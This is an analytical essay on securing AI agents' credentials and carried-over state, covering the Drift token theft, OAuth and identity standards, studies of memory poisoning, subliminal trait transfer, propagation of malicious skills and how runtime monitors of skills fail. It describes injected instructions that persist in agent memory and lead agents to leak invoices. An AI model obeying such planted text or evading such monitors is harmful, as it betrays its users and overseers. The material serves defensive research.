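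Encrypting individual files gives less protection if a thief can also take the key. The *Secrets Management* documentation for Netclaw, another agent, describes an encrypted credentials file whose key is in a neighbouring folder. A thief who takes only the credentials file can't read it, but a sweep like the one that hit OpenClaw might well take the whole directory, including the key, unless the operating system protects the key in some further way. An agent also has to decrypt its memories to use them, which puts them in the computer's working memory and usually means sending them to a model provider as well.

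The operating system's password store, or keychain, is a safer place for a key than a nearby folder, but thieves target it too. Trend Micro found a version of the Atomic macOS infostealer that attackers distributed as OpenClaw skills, the add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. It used a fake dialogue box to get users' passwords and stole their Apple and KeePass keychains. It ignored .env files, where many developers keep keys in plain text, so keys stored there might have been safer from this particular malware than keys in a keychain.

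The third defence is to store secrets apart from the agent's state. OpenClaw lets owners replace a key in the settings file with a reference to a password manager or similar store. The gateway fetches the key when it starts and keeps it in working memory, so someone who copies the settings file gets only the reference. This defence probably gives the most protection for the effort against a quick sweep of files like the one in this case, because it needs no special hardware and covers the keys that work from any machine.

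The references have gaps, which OpenClaw's documentation largely acknowledges. They are optional, and a forgotten plaintext copy in an old backup undoes their benefit. They don't cover credentials that the program creates or renews while running, which seem to include the device key. The gateway also needs a way to open the password manager, and malware that can use the same access can fetch the same secrets. The documentation says the references are "not a process-isolation boundary".

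OpenClaw suggests isolating the agent or using an external credential proxy for credentials that references don't cover. A proxy is a separate program that receives the agent's request, adds the key and passes the request on. If the proxy runs on another machine or under another account, neither the agent nor a thief who gets into its folder has the key. But an agent controlled by malware or misled by a malicious email can still send requests through the proxy. To block harmful requests, the proxy would have to check the contents of each request before adding the key.

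## The Drift token theft and the design of agent credentials

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass sales leads to staff. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned it in 2025. Drift needed standing access to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that gave Drift this access. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they wanted Drift's memories or its name, so this is a fairly pure case of credential theft.

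### Ten days in August

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account, from Google's threat-intelligence group, reports that the theft began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The thieves first counted the records in a customer's Salesforce account, including sales opportunities and support cases. They then requested details of the twenty active users who had logged in most recently, and up to 10,000 support cases in a single query.

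Google thinks the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because people often paste credentials into them when asking for help. The thieves deleted their query jobs afterwards, but this did not affect the logs.

Google's report doesn't include the number of organisations the thieves reached. The usual figure, which isn't a count of confirmed thefts, comes from The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Google told the publication that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted".

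Salesloft later traced the break-in to its account on GitHub, where it kept its code. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs). The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and obtained the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS, or why the tokens were there. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), a security company's analysis, explains the move by deployment secrets that Salesloft stored in GitHub. This explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond Salesloft's quoted statement.

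On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not indicate that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who relied on the notice therefore had no reason to search their support cases for exposed keys until Google issued a public warning on 26 August. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those keys.

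The revocation also missed part of Drift's access. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce's integration with Salesloft resumed on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

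### Why Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests

Each customer's administrator had approved Drift in the company's Salesforce account. In OAuth, such an approval usually produces two tokens. The app sends the *access token* with every request and uses the *refresh token* to get new access tokens, so the administrator doesn't have to approve the app again every hour. Salesloft held Drift's tokens for all these customers, so a single break-in there gave access to hundreds of Salesforce accounts. As SpecterOps puts it, customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way. Strong passwords and second factors for the customers' staff didn't help, because an app with a valid token doesn't log in as a member of staff.

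Salesforce then received requests with tokens it had issued for an app the customer had approved, asking for data the app was allowed to read. Google says the theft didn't involve a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, so Salesforce had no proof of who was sending them. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST stress this weakness in *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation* (2026).

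The requests were valid but looked odd. Eighteen of the twenty internet addresses that Google published were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. One of the thieves' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's servers would have blocked the Tor traffic. It might not have stopped the thieves for long, because they had already been inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have sent requests from there.

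### Which remedies would have helped

An intruder who can only copy stored tokens from that environment is easier to stop than one who can run programs there. Salesloft has not published enough to show which kind of access the thieves had, but the Tor addresses suggest that they mostly used copied tokens from outside the environment.

The easiest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner, and Google advises customers to set session timeouts in Salesforce. The Hacker News reports that the thieves also had refresh tokens, so a fifteen-minute limit on access tokens would only have made them renew every fifteen minutes. A login server can require the app's own secret at each renewal, though an intruder in Drift's cloud may well have found that secret too.

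Refresh tokens that work only once are more useful. Each renewal cancels the old refresh token and returns a new one. If Drift and a thief both hold the same token, whichever uses it second presents a cancelled token, so the server can detect the copy and cut off both. Restoring an old checkpoint can cause a false alarm, because it brings back a used token. In the Drift case, this scheme would probably have raised an alarm within hours or days, depending on how often Drift renewed its tokens. It might not have protected much data, because the thieves got through their targets in about ten days and may have needed only one short session per customer.

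Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even if nobody had noticed anything. A chat agent that collects sales leads has to create contacts, and perhaps look up which company a visitor works for, but it probably doesn't need to read 10,000 support cases at once. Without access to the cases, the thieves would still have taken customer lists, but probably far fewer passwords. However, the available permissions are often broad, and an administrator who wants the product to work will tend to approve whatever it requests. Fisher and Galluzzo point to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth in which the app requests permission for a specific action, such as "create a contact", instead of a broad category of access.

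Token exchange addresses a different problem, which is that an agent using a person's login looks exactly like that person. Fisher and Galluzzo criticise this practice because nobody can later prove who did what. With token exchange, the agent gives the login server evidence of the person's authority and receives a new token that names both the person and the agent. The service can then verify that the person delegated authority to the agent, an arrangement known as authenticated delegation. When one agent passes work to another, the token can also list the earlier agents, but under the standard, services ignore them when making access decisions.

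Better names in the token would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because Salesforce's logs already linked their queries to Drift's connection, and a token with a second name would have been just as easy to steal. Token exchange would have helped if it had replaced the stored tokens. Drift would then have received a token only when a job needed one, and the thieves would have found a few live tokens instead of hundreds. Somebody would still have to decide whose name goes in each token, since background work often has no particular user behind it, and Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within one task.

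Sender-constrained tokens are the remedy that best fits this theft. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend a version called *Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession* (DPoP), in which the app creates a pair of keys and the login server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The app signs a short proof with the private key for every request, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without that key.

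The outcome would have depended on where Drift kept that private key. If it had been in the same store as the tokens, the thieves would have copied both, as happened to the OpenClaw user whose gateway token and device key were in the same folder. If a hardware module or separate signing service had held it, the thieves could not have used the copied tokens over Tor. An intruder inside Drift's environment could still have used that module or service, but Salesloft could then have ended the theft by cutting off the environment, without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. Salesforce would also have had to support key-bound tokens, because the receiving service checks them.

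Workload identity replaces the first secret in the chain, the one a program uses to prove what it is. In systems built on SPIFFE, a widely used set of specifications, a service on each machine uses the operating system to identify the program calling it. The service checks that program against a list of registered programs and issues it a short-lived identity document. The program therefore has no permanent password that could end up in a code repository.

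If SpecterOps is right about the deployment secrets, workload identity could have closed the route from GitHub to AWS, because an intruder who only read the code would have found nothing to reuse. But Salesloft says that the intruder also set up workflows. A workflow in the real GitHub account might have met the identity service's conditions, in which case the service would have issued the intruder a valid identity. To prevent this, Salesloft would have had to approve particular workflows and make sure that a guest user couldn't edit them. Workload identity also wouldn't have replaced the customers' tokens unless Salesforce had agreed to accept Salesloft's workloads directly.

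Keeping secrets outside the agent would not by itself have prevented the theft, because the intruder took Drift's tokens from the cloud environment behind the chat agent, not from a conversation. Moving a secret to a vault helps only if the vault is harder to break into than the agent. It would have been safer for each customer to keep its own token behind a credential proxy. The intruder would then have found no collection of tokens, and could have sent requests only while controlling Drift. But this would have meant much more work for 700 customers, who presumably bought a hosted product to avoid it.

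Even a good vault can't protect secrets that users give back to the agent. Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets those tools request more information from the user during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that tools can request passwords this way, although the protocol discourages it. The password may then stay in the agent's notes, as customers' keys stayed in the support cases.

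On the whole, the theft supports the specialists who would treat agents as ordinary workloads. The thieves didn't need any AI-specific methods, and established defenses would have made the stolen tokens much less useful if Salesloft, Salesforce and the customers had all adopted them.

### One order through the whole chain

The remedies work best together, as the example of a single request shows. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent needs to buy forty sheets of plywood at €45 each, or €1,800 in all. The arrangement below is invented, but the token's fields are standard.

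1. The agent's program starts on the rented machine. A local identity service recognises the program and issues a document for "buyer-01" that lasts an hour. The private key stays in the machine's security chip.
2. The agent asks the company's login server for a token. It sends evidence that the purchasing manager has authorised it, its own identity document, the name of the system it wants to use and a description of the order.
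3. The login server checks the two identities and the manager's permission, then signs a token that lasts five minutes.
4. The agent sends the order to the procurement system with the token and a fresh proof. The security chip signs the proof, which contains the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The procurement system checks the token and the proof, and refuses the proof if it has seen the number before. It then adds €1,800 to the agent's running total and checks that this stays below the monthly limit of €10,000.
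6. The system places the order and records the manager, the agent and the token's number in its log.

| Field in the token | Value | What it tells the procurement system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss (issuer) | furniture-login | Which server signed the token |
| sub (subject) | purchasing-manager | On whose behalf the order comes |
| act (actor) | buyer-01 | Which agent is placing it |
| aud (audience) | procurement | That the token is meant for this system |
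| authorization_details | Order plywood, at most €2,000 | What the agent may do with it |
| iat and exp | 10:00 and 10:05 | When the token starts and stops working |
| jti (token number) | 7f3a91 | Which token to look for in the logs |
| cnf (confirmation) | Fingerprint of buyer-01's public key | Which key must have signed the proof |

A thief who finds this token in a log at 10:02 can't use it without the chip. Even with the chip, the thief could only order plywood from one system, and only for three minutes. A stolen Drift token worked from anywhere, apparently for days.

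Step 2 is the weak point. If the agent orders plywood at three in the morning, the manager is asleep and can't log in to approve the order. The agent could keep a refresh token from an earlier approval, but that is the kind of stored secret that the thieves took from Drift. A better design has the login server record the manager's permission, so that the agent has to prove only its own identity. The company then has one valuable server to defend, the login server, which it already had to defend.

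Asking the manager to approve every order may not be safer, because Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to start clicking "allow" without reading. They compare this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to a phone until its owner approves one. They suggest letting the user approve a plan in advance. For example, on Monday the manager could approve up to €4,000 of plywood and veneer orders for the week.

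None of these checks would catch an agent that stays within its limit but orders the wrong plywood because a supplier's document misled it. SpruceID, which sells identity technology, reasonably argues that limits on what an agent can do still contain the damage after such an attack succeeds. The furniture maker loses at most €2,000 on this token, though an attacker who can mislead the agent once may be able to do it again next week. A commenter under Fisher and Galluzzo's post pointed out that every authorisation can be valid while nobody knows whether the agent is still doing what its user wanted.

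### A new identity for each task or one that lasts

In this example, the token lasts five minutes, but the name "buyer-01" persists. Some specialists would make the identity short-lived too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity that depends on verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model. Services would check this identity at every critical operation. The coalition argues that a permanent account describes agents poorly because they are short-lived and change themselves. It doesn't explicitly call for a new identity for every task, but that would be a natural extension of its proposal.

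*SoulAuth* takes the opposite view for persistent agents. Like Carleton's draft, it gives such an agent an identifier that never changes or passes to another agent, so that old log entries stay unambiguous. Past actions must also stay attached to the identity the system recorded at the time, whatever later happens to the agent's profile. But *SoulAuth* doesn't require an identity for everything that uses AI. A computation that serves one request under an application's identity may not need its own.

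*SoulAuth* separates the question of whether a service recognises an agent from whether it should trust the agent's earlier logins. After a migration, for instance, the agent keeps its identity, but each service has to decide again whether to accept the old session. *SoulAuth* leaves authority entirely to other systems.

Either kind of identity would have drawbacks for the purchasing agent. The furniture maker changed the language model twice in a year, and the agent kept rewriting its own scripts. If the agent's identity depended on the signature of its code and model, every change would give it a new identity, and an auditor asking who overpaid for veneer in March would need a reliable record connecting them all. A lasting identity would make the auditor's job easy, but it would stay the same after somebody tampered with a script, and suppliers would go on trusting the agent. A signature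 check would detect the altered script, but it would miss a false note in the agent's memory unless the signature also covered the memory, and then the identity would change every day.

The two sides are partly addressing different needs. An auditor needs to know which agent took a past action, while a service deciding on a request has to check what software is running now. A system can record both by giving the agent a permanent identifier and putting the current software's signature in its short-lived credential. This seems the better choice for persistent agents, and *SoulAuth*'s rules allow it. A permanent identity is mostly unnecessary for a helper that exists for ten minutes, as long as the log records who started it.

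If each agent identity had been limited to a single task, the Drift thieves would have had fewer usable tokens. But the component that creates those identities needs standing permission to do so, and an intruder who controls it can create any number of apparently legitimate agents. Single-task identities therefore move the long-lived power from the agent to whoever holds replication authority.

The evidence for either design is thin. *SoulAuth* reports that its developers tested their own software against their own rules and found only partial conformance. One gap concerns linking past actions to the permanent identity, which is a major reason for having one.

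### What the standards bodies have settled

Most of the plywood example relies on finished specifications, but some of the parts that agents need across several systems are still drafts.

| Specification | What it adds | Status in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth Token Exchange | A token that can name both user and agent | Finished internet standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a specific action | Finished internet standard, 2023 |
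| DPoP | A token that needs proof of a private key | Finished internet standard, 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Identity for running programs | Published and in use |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Program identity across several systems, including rules for agents | Drafts |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Use of a company login to get access to another service | Draft |
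| Transaction Tokens | The details of one transaction, passed along a chain of services | Draft |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is responsible for everything in the table except SPIFFE. The IETF is a body of volunteers, and the closest it has to a shared position is the workload view that Kasselman and colleagues set out. Transaction Tokens would matter if procurement passed the plywood order on to a payment service. The payment service would receive a token containing the original amount, so an intruder between the two could not change €1,800 to €18,000.

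The OpenID Foundation maintains the standard that many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another company. Its October 2025 white paper on identity for AI agents covers the standards developers can use now and the problems more autonomous agents will raise. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information*, dated 6 March 2026, comes from a threat-modelling subgroup of its community group on AI identity. Both documents are advisory rather than standards. The foundation's more concrete contribution is AuthZEN, a specification for checking access requests with a separate policy service. The procurement system could use it to check whether buyer-01 may order plywood today, so the spending rules need not be in the agent's own files.

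NIST has moved from questions to principles during 2026. Booth and colleagues' concept paper came out as an initial public draft on 5 February, with comments due by 2 April. In an August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argued that companies should start with existing standards and drop bad habits such as shared credentials, permanent keys and over-broad access. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, apparently based on a draft that the August post had recommended. The guidelines cover tokens in general and are not specific to agents.

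On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors, set out ten principles for agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. This is close to *SoulAuth*'s separation of identity from authority, although the summary includes no rule on how long the identity itself should last.

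The tenets were published in a blog post and are not binding. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems. The project now includes agents used by consumers. Shops often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or with an agent that has the person's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but Fisher and Galluzzo say that work is in its early phases.

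People who answered NIST's call for comments disagree about how much has to change. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo said at an October conference that some want to extend existing standards and others want a more radical departure. The first group is larger. One dissenter, commenting under the August post, objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

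## Memories, skills and trained traits that carry harm into a new agent

The Drift thieves wanted records and tokens, which better secrecy would have protected. Adaptive state needs more than secrecy, because an agent acts on what it loads. If the furniture maker gives its purchasing agent's notes to a new agent, a malicious note can change what the new agent buys, even if the file was encrypted and no outsider ever saw it. Whoever receives an agent's memories, skills or trained weights therefore also has to check their integrity, meaning whether anyone has tampered with them and how much they should influence the new agent's actions.

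### Malicious text that outlives the session

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after an agent saves part of a malicious web page in its long-term memory. Their attacker could publish web pages but had no access to the model, the memory or the user's history.

In each trial, the agent first did ordinary-looking tasks that led it to the attacker's page. It then did 20 unrelated tasks, such as looking up a price, while the researchers recorded whether the malicious text was still in memory and how often the agent carried out the attacker's command. They used two lightweight commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and averaged the results over three runs.

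Some agents have a sliding-window memory, which keeps the latest text and drops the oldest. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once the window filled up. The researchers' attack text had a 100% retention rate throughout the experiment because it got the agent to keep renewing it. Other agents search a database for entries similar to the current request. In a database of 3,000 entries, the attack stored about 240 copies of its text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious, although the tasks were unrelated to the attacker's page.

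An agent can keep text in memory without acting on it. Agents that kept their history word for word carried out the command in about 77% of rounds, compared with about 12% for agents that rewrote their experience as reflections and between 3% and 15% for those that distilled it into reusable lessons. Yang and colleagues do not count this as a defence, because one successful attack can leave the agent with a standing rule. Their objection is fair, but the drop is large given that nobody designed these memory methods as defences.

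Three defences that warn the model about outside text worked much less well, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A possible reason, given in the paper's appendix, is that one defence puts marks around untrusted text but applies them only to the current web page, not to the agent's retrieved memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a broader study of such attacks, also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

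The database test began with 300 tasks that steered the agent towards malicious content, far more than most real agents would meet. Renewal in the sliding window depended on the agent returning to the attacker's page, so a list of approved websites would probably have prevented it. The same agent kept its memory throughout, so the experiment did not test a handover to a successor.

A successor that inherits an agent's memory would probably resist malicious instructions stored there no better than its predecessor. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with a malicious instruction added to one tool result in each sequence. Every session began with a context containing only what the memory system retrieved, roughly as a new agent with inherited memory would. All five systems were vulnerable,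 though to very different degrees. Adapting the malicious text to each system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

*MemoryDojo* opens with the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on. *MemoryDojo* also tracks whether the agent retrieves the original entry or a later one that it wrote under the original's influence. An owner who deletes only the original may leave those later entries in place.

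### Traits that pass through unrelated training data

An agent's state may also include trained weights. Retraining a whole model is expensive, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of numbers that they add to the model's existing weights. The most common kind is LoRA, and its "rank" determines how many directions of change it allows.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training can pass a trait from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment goes as follows:

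1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

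Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated this with 25,800 number sequences. A student with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, named the cat 87% of the time. When they retrained all the student's weights instead, the rate was 3%.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can pass its habits to a student through numbers only if the two share a base model. Their theory, roughly, is that models with the same starting weights react to training in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other habits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

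| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

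The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The effect apparently doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one. There were exceptions, including a student that gained 61 percentage points from a teacher that had different starting weights and was trained on data in a different order.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from the adapter. They found the strongest transfer at middling ranks and none with full retraining. Other results weaken this conclusion. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell as the rank rose instead of peaking at middling ranks. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full retraining in a small model.

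The evidence that the effect is fragile looks stronger. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, under a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen. The untrained model mentioned the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed with more complex ideas, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. The paper then introduces a stronger method.

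Fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but it is little help to someone who has to test an adapter from elsewhere. A test with an empty prompt would have shown almost nothing of the wolf trait. Reading the training data may not help either, because a trait can transfer through lists of numbers that contain no message. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number, 40–92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

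These results apply to trained state, not directly to text memories, because training changed the student's weights in every experiment. An agent that reads a list of numbers in its notes keeps the same weights, and the experiments are not evidence that it would develop a preference for wolves. A malicious text memory works only if the model reads something in it that affects its answer.

The two kinds of state overlap when an operator trains a new agent on an old agent's output. Suppose the furniture maker trains an adapter on a year of the purchasing agent's order quantities, and the old agent favored one supplier for no known reason. Deleting the supplier's name from the data might not remove the preference, particularly if both agents use the same base model. The company would do better to record which model produced the data and to test the new agent under the prompts it will use. Nobody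 has shown that a preference for a supplier passes on in this way, so the risk is unmeasured, but the possibility is a reason for caution about trained state.

### When a note turns into a rule

An agent's state can become dangerous even without malicious input. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace what happens as an agent reuses what it has learned in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey with a coded collection of 683 papers. They point out that the consequences of a sentence depend on where the agent stores it. Their example, adapted here to the purchasing agent, is a preference for the fastest option even if it costs more.

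| Where the sentence is | What it can affect |
| --- | --- |
| On a supplier's web page | The current order, if the agent takes the claim seriously |
| In a note about one urgent order in March | The explanation of why that order was expensive |
| In lasting memory, as a preference | Any later order for which the agent retrieves it |
| In a script that ranks quotes | Every ranking, without the model reconsidering it |
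| In a rule for helper agents | Orders by agents that never saw the original note |

Nobody grants a new permission at any of these steps. The agent could always spend up to €10,000 a month. In March it used that permission after comparing quotes, and by June a script was using it to buy from whoever delivers first. A log of permission changes would be empty, although the sentence now controls spending. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", the item's right to influence a later decision.

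An agent usually makes such a promotion because the choice worked, as the fast supplier did for the March order. But the survey argues that one good result is evidence about one order and does not authorise a general rule. Summaries make the problem worse because they can drop a statement's restrictions. "For the trade fair, take the fastest supplier" easily becomes "take the fastest supplier". A summary can also combine harmless-looking fragments, each already approved by a filter, into a harmful instruction.

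Skills are harder to withdraw than notes. In the EVOMAL experiment, which the survey describes, agents wrote new skills by imitating existing ones, including eight malicious skills that the researchers had planted. After the researchers removed those eight, an agent using Qwen3 was still writing and storing skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks by the fifth round. For Gemma 4 the figure was 29.4%, while agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal at once. So an owner who deletes a bad skill also has to look for the skills the agent modelled on it.

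### Checking state before a new agent uses it

State appraisal, the check developed for mobile agents, compared an agent's data with fixed rules. Zhao and Zhao's system for moving agents also verifies changes to state. Free-form notes and scripts that an agent wrote itself need additional checks. Suppose the furniture maker opens a second workshop and gives its new purchasing agent the old agent's notes and script for converting quotes.

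The old agent's operator signs the package before it leaves, and the new workshop verifies the signature on arrival, which reveals any change made on the way. In *Governable Individuals*, a proposal for robots that keep learning, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) add that the receiver's own limits should decide what it accepts, whatever the sender's reputation. Each robot has a written commitment that lists its purpose, authority, skills and permitted bodies. The robot may learn freely within those limits, but only its operator's signature can widen them. A package from the old workshop therefore could not raise the new agent's spending limit, even with a valid signature.

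Every note should also come with its provenance: who wrote it and what it was based on. Otherwise the new agent can't distinguish the owner's instruction from a supplier's suggestion with the same wording. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of how memory defences impair ordinary use, notes that retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes quarantining notes of doubtful origin in a separate store until the agent's runtime, the program that runs it, promotes them to trusted memory. Only structured entries with little authority qualify for promotion. "Veneer supplier, average delay, nine days" would fit this format, but "Call Marta before noon, she is flexible about rush orders" probably wouldn't, even though such knowledge makes an experienced buyer valuable. The paper acknowledges that its design may limit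 what free-form memory can express.

Scripts need a stricter check. Qin and colleagues propose that each skill declare the kinds of effect it needs. The conversion script declares that it reads the quotes folder and writes a comparison table. If the new agent already has both permissions, the runtime admits the script automatically. If the script also needs to send email, which the agent isn't permitted to do, it needs the owner's signature first.

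A declaration can be false, so a monitor also has to watch what the skill does when it runs. Qin and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor on 32 attempts to get around the limits:

| What the monitor examined | Attacks it wrongly allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The name of the action | 75% |
| Suspicious strings in the text | 50% |
| File paths, before running | 25% |
| What the action actually touched, while running | 0% |

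The pattern is plausible, since a script named "convert_quotes" could do something else entirely. But the perfect score on 32 attacks is limited evidence, because the test set included a type of attack that had already defeated the simpler monitors before the researchers built the successful one. The researchers also disclose that they built the systems they assess, and advise readers to weigh the examples accordingly. They built the successful monitor for testing, separate from the runtime they present as a working example.

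The paper also acknowledges a larger limit. Its guarantee holds only if the monitor identifies effects correctly, which is feasible when an agent has a small set of well-defined actions but impossible in general for arbitrary programs. An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer, as OpenClaw can, is close to the case of arbitrary programs.

Good answers to a quiz about its rules are not enough reason to trust a new agent, though a quiz would be the easier check. Qin and colleagues tried a test of this kind on two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both answered all 24 questions identically, so the test could not have detected a swap of one for the other. A longer test might, but it would still cover only the situations its writers had thought of.

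Checking an imported script's effects can still miss bias in its output. A script could read supplier quotes and write a table, using only the access it declared and was allowed, but always rank the same supplier first.

### A signed memory can still be false or harmful

The main objection to signed transfer is that a signed memory can still be false or harmful. The signature shows who supplied the memory and that nobody has changed it since, but an honest agent will sign a false memory that it believes.

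*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested signatures alone against three families of attack. Signatures stopped hidden entries triggered by a matching question, but not fake records of past experience. They also failed when the attacker stored nothing directly but left material in outside documents for the agent to combine into a harmful summary. The signature on that summary is valid because the agent wrote it and signed it with its own key.

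Ouyang and Hou propose recording what influenced each memory as well as who wrote it. Each new memory lists the earlier entries that influenced it, with a score for the strength of each influence. If strong links lead back to an outside source, the new memory inherits the label "untrusted". The agent may still recall it, but a gate blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on it. This stopped all three attack families in a scripted test without a live model. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking scenarios with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which they had deliberately configured to be vulnerable. The attack succeeded in all six with signatures alone and in none when influences were also recorded. In the ordinary configuration, it succeeded in only one of six even without a defence, so the test is better evidence about the gate than about the everyday risk. They, too, were assessing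 their own system, and they left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

The scores are the weak point because they depend on an estimate of which memories influenced a summary. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. A gate that ignores links below 0.30 would catch a direct summary of a malicious email but miss the fifth summary in the chain. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system that allows five steps needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. Such a low threshold will presumably also mark many innocent memories as untrusted.

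A purchasing agent gets most of the information it needs from outside, so it could hardly buy anything if the gate refused every order that relied on a supplier's email. Ouyang and Hou partly address this problem by checking the individual values in a request. The company could let the price come from an email but accept a bank account number only from its approved list of suppliers, and the system could replace a suspicious number with the one on the list.

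Provenance is also useful when a memory turns out to be wrong, because the owner can trace the summaries and scripts that came from it and repair them. Chen and colleagues found little evidence so far on whether such repairs work, especially after the agent starts learning again. Even with a complete record of descent, somebody at the new workshop would still have to compare the note with the delivery dates in the procurement system to find out whether the veneer supplier really delivers nine days late.

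## Restored checkpoints that bring back spent permissions

An owner who finds a bad note in an agent's memory can trace everything that came from it, or restore a checkpoint from before the note arrived. Operators also restore checkpoints after crashes, and many tools let users rewind an agent to try another approach. Restoring a checkpoint resets only the agent's own state. For example, restoring Monday's checkpoint can bring back a permission that a manager has since withdrawn, while the plywood order that the agent placed on Tuesday still stands.

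Researchers have only recently begun to test what happens after a restore. Only 27 of the 435 works Ding and colleagues coded provide any way to roll an agent back. They observe that researchers treat rollback as a feature to add and rarely consider whether it could return authority the agent has already used up.

### What a checkpoint covers

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort checkpoint systems by how much they restore, a limit they call the recovery boundary. They studied five systems closely.

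LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation, the intermediate results and the list of pending steps, but not the project files. LangGraph saves after every step of a workflow. When it restores an earlier checkpoint, it reruns all later steps, including calls to the model and to outside tools.

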